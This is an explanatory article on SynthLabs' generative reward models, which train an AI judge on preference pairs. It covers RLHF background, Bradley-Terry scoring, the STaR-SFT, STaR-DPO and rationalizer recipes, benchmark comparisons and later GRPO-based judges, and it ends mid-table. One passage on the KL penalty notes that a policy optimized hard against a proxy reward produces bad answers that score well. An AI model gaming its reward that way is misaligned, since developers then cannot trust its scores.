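# Generative Reward Models: SynthLabs' method for training AI judges on preference data

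## Scalar reward models, AI judges and the case for combining them

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model (the policy) to give better ones. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, October 2024) proposed using a trained AI judge as the reward model. This judge, GenRM, is a language model that reads a prompt and two candidate answers, often reasons about them in writing, and then picks the better one. Mahan, Phung and colleagues train it on examples with a known preference until its choices match. The paper compares GenRM with two older tools: a reward model that gives every answer a number, and an AI judge with no special training.

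The authors come from Stanford University and SynthLabs, a start-up that grew out of a project at the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. Two of them, Louis Castricato and Nathan Lile, worked on that project and founded SynthLabs with Francis deSouza, a former chief executive of the biotechnology firm Illumina, according to Metz (2024), in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work*. Two other authors, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, had earlier helped invent Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

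"Generative reward model" has since become a general term. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as another name for using a language model as a judge. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies it to any reward model that outputs its score as text. GenRM refers more narrowly to the SynthLabs method.

### Why training needs a score

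A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody knows how to write the second goal as a formula, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability.

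Ouyang's team at OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3, called the policy, answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The team needed a reward model because the policy writes new answers throughout this step, far more than 40 contractors could read. People preferred the output of InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

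### The scalar reward model

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a label saying which answer is better. A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Developers usually connect the numbers to the labels with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

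The function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability that a person prefers the first is about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

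Training minimises the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l that of the rejected one. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the model and 1.31 if it disagrees, so mistakes change the model's weights more than correct predictions do. To build the reward model, developers only need to add a layer to a language model that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes this design.

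During reinforcement learning, the policy does not simply chase the score. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β. Developers accept this penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against it produces bad answers that score well.

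A scalar reward model needs little compute because it outputs a number for each answer and generates no text. It can rank 16 answers by scoring each one once, whereas a judge that compares answers two at a time would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair. Mahan and colleagues grant that scalar models are also accurate on in-distribution data, which comes from the same source as the training data. The first of two limitations they find in earlier methods is that these models generalize poorly to out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source. A scalar model trained on chat preferences may do well on new chat pairs but badly on, say, buggy code.

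*Generative Reward Models* uses RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) as its out-of-distribution test. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four categories, and each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected answer. A reward model earns a point when it ranks the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The benchmark's designers looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a factual error or a bug. The table lists the categories and the designers' own test scores for ArmoRM, a purpose-built reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, a general chat model.

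| Category | Pairs | What the pairs test | ArmoRM | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Telling a thorough, correct reply from a weaker one | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Trick questions and near-miss answers, some of them designed to fool AI judges | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests, and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words | 92.2% | 69.2% |
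| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code and mathematics against versions with errors | 97.3% | 78.5% |

These numbers are evidence against the general claim that conventional reward models fail outside their training data. The small specialized model roughly ties with a model almost nine times its size on easy chat and beats it by 18 to 23 points on everything else. How well a reward model generalizes probably depends heavily on its training data. Sources also disagree about how the two kinds of reward model compare. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still ranks generative reward models behind conventional ones on such benchmarks, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes generative ones as more accurate.

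### The untrained judge

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. The team at Anthropic wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, the "constitution". For each comparison, they showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one principle drawn at random, and asked whether reply (A) or (B) fitted the principle better. The probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters became the label. The team mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained an ordinary reward model on them.

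This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Anthropic's version changes only the source of the labels and still uses a scalar model for scoring. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones whose harmlessness training had used human labels. Developers can also drop the scalar model and ask the language model for the reward directly, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also calls RLAIF.

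*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the untrained judge its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". Six models answered 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. In the best-known result for such judges, GPT-4, given only a prompt, agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans.

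That comparison leaves out ties. When Zheng and colleagues included ties and counted a judge's self-contradictions as ties, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, where chance is 33%. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but "over 80% agreement" describes only the cases where both sides had a clear favourite. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs. That matters for training because two answers from the same policy are often close in quality.

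A large language model can act as a judge without training on preference data, and its pretraining text covers most topics that people ask about. A developer can change the judging criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a scalar model would need new labels and more training. The language model can also give reasons for its verdict, which a developer can check.

The errors of AI judges are well documented. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. The researchers also padded answers by rephrasing a list and pasting the copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Newer judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that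 three of the five models it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

Such quirks contribute to the second limitation that Mahan and colleagues identify, which is that an AI judge used as the only evaluator may not share the preferences of actual users. In their example, a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark"; the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge picks the second because it has more detail, although the user asked for two. The example is hand-picked, but it shows how the mismatch can arise: a prompt that lists helpfulness, depth and level of detail as criteria leaves the model to decide how much each one counts, and nothing in the procedure corrects the model when users would weigh them differently.

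### Training the judge on preference labels

Mahan and colleagues combine the two approaches by training an AI judge on the same preference pairs that a scalar model would use. The judge keeps what it learned from its original training and learns from the labels what these particular users want. It needs no extra output layer because its verdict is text, the letter A or B, with or without written reasoning before it.

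This creates a practical problem. Standard reinforcement learning wants a number for each answer, and the judge supplies a comparison between two. The authors bridge the gap by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. Write p for the probability that y₁ beats y₂. Then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

p / (1 − p) = e^(r₁ − r₂)

r₁ − r₂ = log( p / (1 − p) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. If a judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the first answer's reward exceeds the second's by log 4, about 1.39. A probability of 0.73 gives a difference of 1.0, which matches the earlier example.

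Training needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. Earlier RLHF work subtracted a baseline from each reward, which was the score of a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, written by a person or sampled from the starting model. With that baseline, the policy in effect maximises the log-odds that its answer beats the reference. Any model that can estimate the probability that one answer beats another can therefore supply the reward. A language model can do so through the probability it assigns to the letter A, or through the share of votes for A when it judges the same pair many times.

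"Generative Reward Models" calls its approach "strictly more general" than Bradley-Terry, which gives each answer a single score and so limits which combinations of preferences it can represent. If answer A beats B with probability 0.8, and B beats C with probability 0.8, the two score differences of 1.39 add up to 2.77, and A must beat C with probability 0.94. Real preferences may not follow this rule. A reader might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no three scores can represent all three preferences. A judge that reads both answers together can output any probability for any pair, so it can represent these circular preferences as well as everything a scalar model can.

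The derivation of the log-odds formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which a judge's preferences need not satisfy. If those preferences are circular, log(p / (1 − p)) can still be computed, but it only measures how an answer compares with one particular reference, and a different reference could reverse the ranking of two answers. A judge with position bias also gives different rewards depending on the order in which it sees the answers, whereas a scalar model avoids this by scoring each answer separately.

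Overconfidence may be the most awkward of these problems, because log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. A probability of 0.99 gives a reward difference of 4.6, and a unanimous vote gives an infinite one. Bai and colleagues found a related problem in 2022 when they had their labelling model reason in writing before giving a label. The reasoning favoured one answer so strongly that the model's probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and they got better results by clamping the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

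Mahan and colleagues mention a second method that avoids the conversion by feeding the judge's verdicts directly to a training method that accepts pairs, such as DPO. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), two of whom had co-written the earlier paper with Mahan, later used this approach to train policies with trained judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

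## How SynthLabs trains a judge on preference pairs

The judge starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Mahan and colleagues show it the user's conversation, the two answers under the headings "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and instructions adapted from the prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for untrained judges. Under these instructions, the judge should pick the assistant that better follows the user's request, considering factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignoring the order and length of the answers. Zheng's prompt allowed ties, but SynthLabs removed that option, so the verdict is always A or B.

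The training pairs come from two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs on general instruction following, labeled by an AI model. UltraInteract covers multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic.

### The answer-only judge

The answer-only judge outputs a single letter. To train it, Mahan and colleagues minimise

L = −E[ log π(I | x, y₁, y₂) ]

Here x is the user's prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, I is the correct letter, π is the probability that the judge gives to that letter, and E is the average over the training pairs. The loss is the ordinary next-token prediction loss applied to one token. It is 0.51 when the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

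Before training, the model agreed with only 52.25% of the labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs when it had to answer with a letter straight away, barely better than chance. After training, it agreed with 73–74%.

### Three recipes for a reasoning judge

When the same untrained model writes a short comparison before giving its verdict, its agreement on UltraFeedback rises from 52.25% to 67.75%. Mahan and colleagues therefore wanted to train the reasoning as well as the verdict. But a preference pair comes with a label and no reasoning to imitate, so they tried three approaches.

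**STaR-SFT** follows the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own successes. The judge reads a pair, writes reasoning r and gives a verdict. The researchers discard every sample with the wrong verdict and train the judge to reproduce the rest by supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

L = −E[ log π(r, I | x, y₁, y₂) ]

The probability covers the whole text, so the judge learns each word of the reasoning along with the final letter.

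A correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning when only two verdicts are possible. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a similar judge answers yes or no at random, its reasoning passes the filter for correct answers half the time. Suppose a judge with 68% accuracy knows the answer for 36% of pairs and guesses on the other 64%. Half of the guesses are correct, so lucky guesses produce 32 of every 68 correct verdicts, or 47% of the reasoning that the judge then learns to imitate.

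**STaR-DPO** makes use of the failures too. For the same two answers, it takes one sample that reached the right verdict (r_w, I_w) and one that reached the wrong verdict (r_l, I_l), and contrasts them by DPO. Writing c for the prompt and both answers, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(r_w, I_w | c) / π_ref(r_w, I_w | c) ) − β log( π(r_l, I_l | c) / π_ref(r_l, I_l | c) ) ) ]

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the judge, and β, which SynthLabs set to 1.0, scales the comparison. When the judge matches its frozen copy, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio for the successful text grows relative to the ratio for the failed one. Training uses only pairs that the judge sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because the others don't supply both a successful and a failed text.

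**The rationalizer** removes the guessing. A model sees both answers and the correct verdict, and explains why, say, response A is better than response B. The judge then learns to produce the explanation and the verdict without seeing the label:

L = −E[ log π(r | x, y₁, y₂) + log π(I | x, y₁, y₂, r) ]

The two terms add up to the STaR-SFT loss, so only the source of r differs. Every pair now yields a training example, including pairs the judge would have got wrong. But an explanation written from a known verdict may be quite unlike the reasoning used to reach one.

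(The paper prints its general STaR loss and its STaR-DPO loss with the opposite sign. Minimising those versions would train the judge towards the wrong outputs.)

Training runs in three rounds. The researchers split each dataset into three equal parts, one per round, so each part of UltraFeedback has about 20,000 pairs. In each round, the latest judge generates reasoning for a new part and then trains on that reasoning, without any samples from earlier rounds.

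### Which recipes worked

The table gives accuracy after the first and third rounds. All the scores use a majority vote over 32 samples.

| Recipe | UltraFeedback, after training on UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after training on UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, after training on UltraInteract | RewardBench, after training on UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 77.8% |
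| STaR-SFT | 68.6 → 67.4% | 77.3 → 77.1% | 75.0 → 80.1% | 74.2 → 72.0% |
| STaR-DPO | 71.3 → 73.6% | 81.3 → 82.6% | 86.5 → 90.2% | 78.0 → 79.2% |
| Rationalizer | 73.1 → 73.2% | 75.8 → 69.5% | 85.1 → 90.8% | 68.6 → 58.2% |

STaR-DPO was the only method that ended above the untrained judge in every column. (The paper's text reports 73.9% and 81.9% for it after UltraFeedback training, slightly different from the table of results by round.) STaR-SFT did not help on UltraFeedback but gained about 11 points over the untrained judge on UltraInteract. The rationalizer matched STaR-DPO on familiar data but got worse on RewardBench with each round, and after UltraInteract training it ended not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

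Mahan and colleagues illustrate the effect of STaR-DPO with the request for two ocean animals, where the untrained judge preferred the more detailed list of three. The trained judge also starts by writing that "Dolphin and shark" lacks depth, but it then adds that the user asked for two species and the other answer names three, and it picks "Dolphin and shark". Both judges had the same instructions, so in this case training changed how much weight the judge gave each factor.

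### What majority voting adds

A reasoning judge can write different reasoning each time it sees the same pair, so Mahan and colleagues sample 32 comparisons and take the more common verdict. Voting raises the accuracy of the final STaR-DPO judge trained on UltraFeedback from 72.1% to 73.6% on UltraFeedback and from 79.2% to 82.6% on RewardBench. The judge trained on UltraInteract gains nearly five percentage points on both tests.

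Those gains take much more compute, since the judge must write out its reasoning 32 times for each comparison. They also account for almost all of the reasoning judge's lead over the answer-only judge, which scores 78.9% on RewardBench after the same UltraFeedback training. With a single sample, the reasoning judge, STaR-DPO, is only 0.3 points ahead.

Voting barely helps the rationalizer trained on UltraInteract. Its score rises from 90.4% to 90.8% on UltraInteract and stays at 58.2% on RewardBench. Voting can only help where the samples disagree, so this judge probably gives nearly the same verdict whatever reasoning it writes. It would then be much like an answer-only judge with an explanation attached, which is a plausible result of training on explanations written with the verdict already given.

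### Whether reasoning from another source harms the judge

Mahan and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, that the rationalizer fails because its training text is "off-policy", meaning unlike what the judge would write by itself. The judge can reproduce the borrowed reasoning on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it writes something its training didn't cover.

Their comparison cannot establish this, because the rationalizer also had a much higher learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. The appendix gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the rationalizer and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for STaR-SFT, STaR-DPO and the answer-only judge. Steps 20 times larger could alone produce a judge that fits its training data and loses general skills a little more each round. The smaller steps may also explain why STaR-SFT barely changed on UltraFeedback. The appendix also lists a rationalizer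 trained at the lower rate with IPO, a method related to DPO, but the table of results by round has no scores for it.

In a more informative set of runs, the researchers kept the STaR-SFT recipe but changed which model wrote the reasoning for the first round. In the second and third rounds, the judge trained on its own samples as usual.

| Source of first-round reasoning | UltraFeedback, rounds 1, 2, 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
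|---|---|---|
| The judge itself (8B) | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4% | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5, 70.1, 69.6% | 77.1, 68.8, 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 62.9, 68.6, 71.7% | 69.6, 75.6, 78.3% |

The GPT-4 runs fit the hypothesis. Training on GPT-4's reasoning made the judge worse than it was with no training, and two rounds of training on the judge's own samples then raised it above its untrained level. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning stayed at 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench.

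The Llama 70B run is hard to reconcile with this. The borrowed reasoning did no visible harm in the first round, but the judge lost nearly 14 points on RewardBench when it later trained on its own samples. Mahan and colleagues understate this drop by calling it "somewhat worse" generalization.

Three other groups published work on trained reasoning judges in August 2024, two months before the SynthLabs paper, and all three used reasoning from another model at some stage. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built a hybrid that writes a critique of one answer, then passes both to an added layer that outputs a score. The model first learned to write critiques by imitating Llama 3.1 405B. Training the scoring layer on the 405B model's critiques instead of the model's own lowered the RewardBench score by 5.60 points for an 8B model and 3.03 points for a 70B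 model.

This is good evidence for a narrow version of the SynthLabs hypothesis, that a scorer should train on the kind of critique it will be given in use. It does not show that critiques from another model are poor training data. The version trained on its own critiques had also learned from the 405B model how to write critiques, and it beat a conventional reward model by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B.

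Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a judge, also named GenRM, that reads one solution to a problem and answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The probability of "Yes" becomes the score. For grade-school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training reasoning with a correct reference solution to consult. The judges were smaller Gemma models that never saw the reference. Much like the rationalizer, they trained on reasoning that another model had written with a hint, yet what they learned carried over to harder problems. By selecting from Gemini's solutions to competition problems, a judge trained on grade-school problems raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%. The kind of hint may matter, because a reference solution helps a model locate the error, while a verdict alone only tells it which conclusion to justify.

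The method in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to STaR-SFT, but it produced a very different result. It needs no human preference labels. A model answers a user's instruction and then a slightly altered version of it, and the method treats the second answer as the worse one. The judge, Llama 3 70B Instruct, judges each pair 15 times, and the researchers keep one correct judgment at random. With imitation alone, the judge's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after the first round, which used judgments written by Mixtral, another company's model, and to 88.3% after five rounds.

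So imitation can work, and borrowed reasoning can generalize. Wang's team used a judge almost nine times larger, and its artificial pairs probably had clearer winners. The team also restarted from the original weights each round, whereas SynthLabs kept training the same model. Any of these differences could explain the better result. A mismatch between borrowed and native reasoning may well have contributed to the rationalizer's collapse, but the learning rate is at least as plausible a cause. Rerunning the training at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ would be an easy test.

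### From STaR to reinforcement learning

By 2025, researchers were replacing STaR's rounds of sampling and filtering with reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called GRPO. The judge writes several comparisons of the same two answers. Each earns a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and GRPO rescales the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

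Suppose six of eight samples are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct sample gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only two are right, the correct ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes samples with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. GRPO and STaR-DPO both learn from failures, and neither gets a signal from a group whose samples are all right or all wrong. But GRPO draws new samples throughout training, while SynthLabs' STaR-DPO runs drew them only once per third of the dataset.

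*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same base model SynthLabs had used. The training data were the 22,000 synthetic pairs previously used to train EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge, with two rounds of DPO. J1 scored 85.7% on RewardBench against EvalPlanner's 83.0%. On JudgeBench, a harder test that gives credit only if the judge is right with the two responses shown in either order, J1 scored 42.0% against 30.2%. The advantage was smaller for 70B judges. J1 scored 60.0% against 56.6% on JudgeBench, and EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench. GRPO looks better than DPO on this evidence, though not by a wide margin everywhere.

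J1 also addresses position bias through training, whereas SynthLabs tells the judge in its prompt to ignore the order of the answers. One version of J1 is rewarded only if it picks the better answer in both orders. On a set of pairs with checkable answers, this 8B judge still reversed its verdict in 29% of cases when the order changed, down from 44% for the untrained model.

DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its own principles for scoring an answer, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Whitehouse and colleagues write that the 27B model first learned from about 1.27 million judging examples and then went through reinforcement learning on 237,000 more. They report that the 70B version of J1, trained on far less data, beat it by 69.6% to 62.2% on a large benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They credit the quality of their synthetic pairs, but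 the 70B J1 was also more than twice the size of DeepSeek-GRM. The 8B version of J1 scored 59.8%, below DeepSeek-GRM.

SynthLabs also changed its own method. Raychev and colleagues compared four ways to get a reasoning judge from Qwen3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The untrained model agreed with 60.0% of the labels. Agreement rose to 60.7% with STaR, 64.7% when the model was trained to imitate a 32B model's reasoning, and 83.2% with GRPO.

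This result does not show that GRPO would have beaten the 2024 method by 20 points, because the judge was a different model, it compared short stories, and its labels came from a larger trained judge. The paper also doesn't specify whether "STaR" means STaR-SFT or STaR-DPO. STaR's gain of 0.7 points resembles the flat STaR-SFT result on UltraFeedback, where STaR-DPO gained almost six points. If the 2026 test used STaR-SFT, GRPO's largest lead was over the weaker of the two 2024 versions.

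The 2026 recipe also included a consistency bonus, which had no effect. A correct sample earned 2 points instead of 1 if the majority verdict was right in both orders. But the bonus doubled every correct reward in a group, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the doubling, so rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and of 2, 2, 0, 0 both become +1, +1, −1, −1. Raychev and colleagues point this out and do not credit the bonus with any of the improvement.

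STaR, DPO and GRPO, as these teams used them, grade only the verdict, so a judge can still reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) measures the reasoning separately, for judges trained by SFT, DPO, GRPO and newer methods. GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback on two answers into a checklist of three to seven points, extracts the claims in the judge's critique, and matches the two lists. The score is twice the amount of matching divided by the combined length of the lists, so it falls when the critique misses points the person raised or adds other claims.

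## Accuracy against Bradley-Terry models on familiar and new data

Mahan and colleagues claim that a trained judge is about as accurate as a Bradley-Terry reward model on familiar data and much more accurate on new data. They tested this in two experiments, training models on UltraFeedback in one and UltraInteract in the other. Both experiments used RewardBench as the new data, and every model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Besides the usual scalar model, they tested PairRM, a 2023 design that reads both answers together, as a judge does, but outputs numbers instead of text.

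### The two experiments

Some entries in the table are limits, because the authors' text names only the best model in a group.

| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | PairRM | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge (STaR-DPO) | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 73–74% | 73–74% | 73–74% | 73.9% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, all | below 78.9% | below 78.9% | 78.9% | 81.9% | 77.8% |
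| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, Safety | at most 81.8% | 81.8% | at most 81.8% | 91.0% | – |
| UltraInteract | UltraInteract | about 94% | about 94% | – | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, Reasoning | below 50% | at most 70.8% | 70.8% | 87.2% | 76.6% |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, other categories | below 78.0% | below 78.0% | below 78.0% | 75.0% | 78.0% |

The four models trained on UltraFeedback score about the same on familiar data, about six points above the untrained judge. On RewardBench, which tests them on new data, the two trained judges score higher than the scalar Bradley-Terry model and PairRM. The reasoning judge scores three points higher than the answer-only judge, and nearly all of that lead comes from majority voting.

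The exception is Safety, where the reasoning judge leads PairRM by nine points and the answer-only judge does no better than PairRM. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback mostly rewards following instructions, whereas the right answer in many Safety pairs is a refusal. A judge that writes out its reasoning can identify a request as dangerous even if its training data rarely covered safety. Mahan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

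The gaps between models are larger in the UltraInteract results. On familiar problems, the Bradley-Terry model and PairRM make about 6 errors per 100 pairs and the reasoning judge makes 10, so the abstract's description of accuracy as "comparable" overstates the judge's performance. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, the order reverses. The Bradley-Terry model does worse than guessing there, so it must have learned a cue that points to the wrong answer more often than the right one.

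Training on mathematics, code and logic also lowered the reasoning judge's score on the rest of RewardBench by three points, so the model was a better judge of chat and safety without that training.

### What the abstract's percentages mean

The abstract gives the margins between methods as percentages, which look like percentage points but are relative differences. It puts the untrained judge up to 36% behind Bradley-Terry on familiar data, and the trained judge up to 31% ahead of the untrained one. The UltraInteract scores reproduce both figures, allowing for rounding:

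94 / 68.8 = 1.37

90.2 / 68.8 = 1.31

In percentage points, the gaps are about 25 and 21.

The paper gives the untrained judge's RewardBench score as 77.8% in some places and 75.2% in another. The abstract's claim that the trained judge beats the untrained one by 2–6% on new data probably uses the 77.8% figure. The final reasoning judges scored 79.2% after training on UltraInteract and 82.6% after training on UltraFeedback, which are relative gains of 1.8% and 6.2% over 77.8%, but about 5% and 10% over 75.2%. The smaller gain over 77.8% is only 1.4 percentage points, and with 2,985 test pairs, chance alone can move a score near 78% by about 1.5 points in either direction.

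The abstract's most striking number is that GenRM beats Bradley-Terry by 10–45% on new data. The text never states Bradley-Terry's overall RewardBench scores, but they can be inferred if this range is also relative and refers to the same final judges:

82.6 / 1.10 ≈ 75

79.2 / 1.45 ≈ 55

On this reading, the scalar model scored about 75% after training on UltraFeedback, about 7 points behind the judge, and about 55% after training on UltraInteract, about 24 points behind. In the second case, the scalar model had trained on a narrow set of problems and did little better than guessing. The 7-point gap is more relevant to a general assistant, whose developers would normally train the reward model on varied data.

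### Whose preferences the labels record

The abstract also describes GenRM's verdicts as matching human preference judgments, which neither experiment measures. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and UltraInteract pairs a correct attempt at a problem with an incorrect one. The 73.9% score on UltraFeedback therefore measures how often the trained 8B judge's choices match GPT-4's, which do not always match people's. RewardBench does not establish a match with human preferences either, since its designers favoured pairs in which one answer has a checkable fault.

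The experiments show that training makes a judge agree more with whatever labels it receives. Training on users' labels would presumably make it agree more with users, but that is an extrapolation.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which Rafailov co-wrote, provides a more direct test, using Reddit users' votes on short stories as labels. Bradley-Terry and generative reward models both reached 78% accuracy after training, while the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Training on human labels therefore helped both kinds of model outperform an otherwise much stronger one. Their equal scores support the claim that the two methods are equally accurate on familiar data, and give no reason to prefer a generative judge for this task.

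### Does the advantage on new data hold up?

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *GRAM*. They trained a scalar model and an answer-only judge on the same preference dataset, again starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scalar model was more accurate on familiar data (69.3% to 66.8%), but the judge was more accurate on RewardBench (80.0% to 74.1%), leading in all four categories by between 5 and 8 points. The results were much the same with 3B models, with the judge ahead by 78.8% to 72.8% on RewardBench.

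These scores are very close to the 2024 ones. SynthLabs' answer-only judge scored 78.9% on RewardBench, and the inferred score for its scalar model was about 75%. Two teams using different training data found that a judge that writes no reasoning beat a scalar model by roughly four to six points. This is the best evidence that the 2024 result was not due to chance, and it suggests that much of the advantage over scalar models comes from something other than reasoning.

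Wang and colleagues also show that part of the gap can be closed. When they trained the scalar model to write answers as well as score them, its RewardBench result rose from 74.1% to 77.4%, and its accuracy on familiar data rose too. The same change made the 3B scalar model slightly worse on both tests, so it is not a dependable fix. The judge also improved with label smoothing and an extra stage of training on unlabelled pairs of answers, reaching 85.1% on RewardBench and 70.4% on familiar data, ahead of the plain scalar model on both.

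### Where the advantage might come from

The training formula cannot explain the difference, because an answer-only judge and a scalar model minimise nearly the same loss. Before a language model outputs a letter, it computes a raw number for each option, here Z_A and Z_B. Counting only those two options, the probability of A is

π(A) = e^(Z_A) / (e^(Z_A) + e^(Z_B)) = σ(Z_A − Z_B)

If A is the preferred answer, the judge's loss is −log σ(Z_A − Z_B), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with Z values in place of rewards.

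Label smoothing changes the target from complete certainty to, say, 90% for the preferred letter. Wang and colleagues show that this adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + ε(Z_A − Z_B)

With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the judge gives the preferred letter a probability of 0.9. Penalizing higher probabilities could also curb the extreme log-odds that an overconfident judge produces, but smoothing alone raised the judge's RewardBench score only from 80.0% to 80.7%.

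Unlike the scalar model, the judge reads both answers together and replies through its original output layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model's simpler task makes it more likely to overfit, meaning to learn quirks of the training data, while the judge's longer and more varied input forces it to learn something more general. They do not isolate this effect in an experiment.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that separates these features. This model reads a single answer, as a scalar model does, but its reward is the probability of "Yes" from the existing output layer. The paper mainly studies a third type, the implicit reward model, which is a language model trained by DPO. Its score for an answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The table gives average accuracy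 for six base models of 1B to 8B parameters after training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

| Test | Scalar | Yes/no judge | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
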